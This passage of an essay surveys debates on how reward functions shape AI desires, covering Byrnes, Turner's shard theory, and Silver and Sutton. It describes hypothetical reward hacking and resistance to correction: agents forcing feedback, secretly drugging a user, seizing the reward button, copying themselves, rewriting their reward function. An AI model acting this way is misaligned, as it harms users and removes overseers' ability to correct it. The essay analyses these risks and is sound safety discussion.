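Byrnes has two ideas for choosing what an agent takes pride in. Someone might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine, comes to admire others who love it, and then wants to be like them. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AI because, if the agent learns from one person's approval, appearing honest works just as well as being honest, which brings back the problem with detected lies. He prefers to start with an agent that hates being confused, hoping it will come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He thinks his own honesty developed this way, but admits that the plan looks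 convoluted and that he hasn't worked out the mechanism.

### Fitting desires to reward

Even with a good reward function, designers have to decide how long it should keep shaping the agent. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* distinguishes learning about the world, such as hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, from learning what to want, such as getting into a new hobby after enjoying it. The more an agent's desires adjust to its rewards, the more closely they fit the reward function, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, an agent rewarded for positive human feedback might learn to extract it by force.

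The opposite mistake is under-sculpting, in which the adjustment stops too early. The agent keeps the desires it happened to pick up first, which may not extend well to new situations. Byrnes imagines an agent that values deference to human control and is considering whether to talk an unhappy fundamentalist out of their religion. Some of the ideas it associates with deference favour the plan and others count against it. A person would think again and consult their social feelings, but an agent without such feelings has only these conflicting ideas to go on.

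He sees no setting that avoids both dangers. His best hope is to stop only certain updates, as the human brain may do by learning about people only when they are present.

People who avoid addictive drugs show how desires can depart from the reward function. Suppose a drug gives an immediate reward of 10, and someone who has never tried it gives it a value of −3. A single dose would produce a prediction error of 13, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value would jump to −3 + 6.5 = 3.5. If the person never takes the drug, the value stays at −3. Some people take disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, or naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. Byrnes describes them as editing their own reward function to agree with their values.

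We usually admire people who protect their goals, but an artificial agent that does so is a problem for its programmers. Nobody can correct an agent that avoids experiences that would change its goals, or that rewrites its reward function.

The drug case is less clear-cut than Byrnes suggests, because value is an estimate of all the reward still to come. Withdrawal, illness and a family's disappointment are unpleasant too, so a person might refuse the drug because they expect less reward in the long run. A drug that felt wonderful for life and harmed nobody would be a better test. Many people would probably refuse that too, but this is a guess. And once people have felt the reward, their desires can change against their earlier wishes, as happens in addiction.

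### Reward as a teacher

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued instead in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward's main role is to change an agent by strengthening whatever computations came just before it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn how the button works, but this gives it no reason to seize the button, because nothing has reinforced thoughts about doing so.

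Quintin Pope and Turner applied this to people in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). In their example, a baby tastes juice, an innate circuit responds to the sugar, and the brain strengthens whatever led to the juice. At first, the baby only tends to reach for a nearby pouch. As the child learns more about the world, this tendency grows into a desire that can guide plans, such as going to the kitchen. Pope and Turner call such a desire a shard, and suggest that a person's values consist of many shards that become active in different situations. On this account, fairly crude innate rewards and a lot of experience may be enough to produce complicated human values.

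The agents in CoinRun ran past the coin to the end of the level, as Turner would expect. People who avoid drugs also behave as Turner would expect, if their existing desires count against acquiring a new one. But a shard may not be a desire that the designer would like. Turner's argument is a reason to think that agents are less likely to pursue reward itself, but not that their goals are more likely to be human-like.

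Pope and Turner share Byrnes's assumption that the cortex learns almost everything within a lifetime. They disagree with him mainly about how much evolution had to build into the reward function to make people care about one another. The variety of cell types in the hypothalamus cannot settle the dispute. A 2012 model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, described in Asterisk, supports the view that less had to be built in. It started with an innate detector for one thing making another move, which it used to learn to recognise hands. It then learned to tell where people were looking by assuming that they tend to look at hands. A crude signal can therefore lead to a sophisticated concept, though recognising where someone is looking is still far from caring about them.

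People with little social feeling are hard to explain with a theory that relies mostly on experience, since many of them grow up surrounded by ordinary kindness. The theory could still explain them if they lacked one crude reward that most children have, such as comfort from a smile. The remaining disagreement would be about how many social rewards there are and how specialised they must be.

Moral change is harder to explain by innate rewards. A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that culture transmits much of morality, since people with much the same genes once accepted slavery and later condemned it. The reader claimed that almost nobody objected to slavery before the eighteenth century, which ignores the objections of enslaved people. But public opinion did change, and a fixed reward function alone cannot explain that. Byrnes can answer that people absorb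 their culture through approval reward. If so, a machine given that reward would be able to take on norms, but which norms it adopted would depend on those around it.

Byrnes also replies to Turner that the robot may have no interest in the button at first, but it keeps learning, and each error moves its values closer to the true reward. A capable agent explores widely, understands how its training works and can imagine plans it has never tried, so it has many chances to discover that controlling the button brings reward. The reply is strongest for an agent with unlimited time in a small, fully explored world, where most reinforcement-learning methods end up maximising reward. In other settings, as Byrnes acknowledged in a discussion of *Reward Function Design*, a trained agent may or may not care about reward, or even know about it.

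The two positions are therefore closer than they appear from their slogans. Turner describes an agent that has not yet learned that it can obtain reward directly, and Byrnes describes the pressure to seek it once the agent has learned this. The growing sensitivity of OpenAI's o3 to graders fits Byrnes's account, but Hacker-Opus showed no sign of seeking reward beyond its task. Learners can evidently come to pursue reward, but the evidence so far doesn't show that capable learners always do.

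### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who formalised TD learning, are more confident that engineers can write suitable rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems will have to learn mainly from their own actions, because from human text they can learn only what people already know. The rewards would come from measurable effects in the world. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. A neural network would combine such measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination.

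Byrnes replied that the proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved. The agent can get more reward by forcing people to give feedback if the reward includes human feedback, or by altering the people if it includes signs of happiness. He challenges anyone to write a reward function for human well-being and promises to explain how an agent could exploit it. For instance, a health assistant rewarded for a low heart rate could secretly give its user a beta blocker.

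Silver and Sutton expect that if an agent's behaviour began to worry people, their concern would change the reward function before the harm became serious. This is plausible for the heart-rate assistant, whose user would notice something wrong and complain. Byrnes answers that lowering a plan's value comes too late if the plan succeeds the first time, as when an agent copies itself elsewhere or takes control of its reward. The two sides disagree less about how reward works than about whether people will notice an agent's worst mistakes while they can still stop it.

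The human cases don't clearly favour either side. Addiction treatment shows that changing a reward can change behaviour, but patients have usually agreed to the treatment. An agent that avoided correction as carefully as some people avoid drugs would not agree to have its reward changed. People with little social feeling can learn to behave well when their conduct has reliable consequences, but this tells us little about how they would act without those consequences.

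### Looking for the brain's teachers

Adam Marblestone thinks neuroscientists could make the reward function less of a guess by searching for the brain's internal teaching signals and comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. Prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, and meadow voles, which mostly do not, would be an obvious choice. If the two had similar learning systems but differed in a few hypothalamic circuits, and if swapping the activity of those circuits between species changed the animals' attachments, researchers would have part of a social reward function.

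Marblestone also mentions Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI safety could learn from maternal instinct, which lets a baby influence a far more capable adult. He considers the idea speculative but thinks researchers could turn it into a programme of study.

Songbirds offer the best-understood example of a reward that depends on something inside the learner. Their dopamine neurons signal mistakes in their own song. A young bird judges each note against its memory of an adult's song, so a listener who didn't know that memory could not work out the reward. This supports Byrnes's claim that brains use such rewards, though the bird is still judging its own behaviour, and matching a remembered sound is much simpler than compassion.

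A practical weakness of the proposal is that a brain map shows a circuit's connections but not what the circuit rewards. Researchers would also need recordings and interventions, and results from voles might not transfer to people. Marblestone accepts that even a complete account of human steering might not show how to steer a superintelligence.

### If language models are enough

Marblestone also makes a larger concession, that Byrnes's model would have little relevance to AI safety if language models can reach general intelligence without brain-like learning. Byrnes expects that they cannot, but this is a forecast about engineering that nothing in the neuroscience of reward supports.

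Language models also seem to acquire some human-like goals without human reward machinery. The reader who stressed culture pointed to Anthropic's Claude, which can reason in detail about unfamiliar moral problems. They attributed this to human writing and to later training on principles that Anthropic chose. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that models built on imitating humans might also keep human-like goals as reinforcement learning made them more capable.

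Byrnes limits his argument to language models whose abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. The same commenter noted that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of training. So the objection could weaken Byrnes's reasons for studying the brain while making his warning about behaviorist rewards more relevant.

Some people who lack ordinary social feeling can explain perfectly well what a kind person would do, which is a reason not to rely on moral reasoning alone. A language model is somewhat different, because its first training teaches it to continue human text, including text in which people act kindly. That could give it a disposition to act kindly as well as knowledge of what kindness is. But the model does not choose its training tasks, so it cannot protect that disposition the way a person can by refusing a drug that would weaken it.

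The important question is whether the disposition survives long training that never rewards kindness. Hacker-Opus may have behaved well when there was no grader because, in those situations, reward had not yet replaced the behaviour it learned by imitation.
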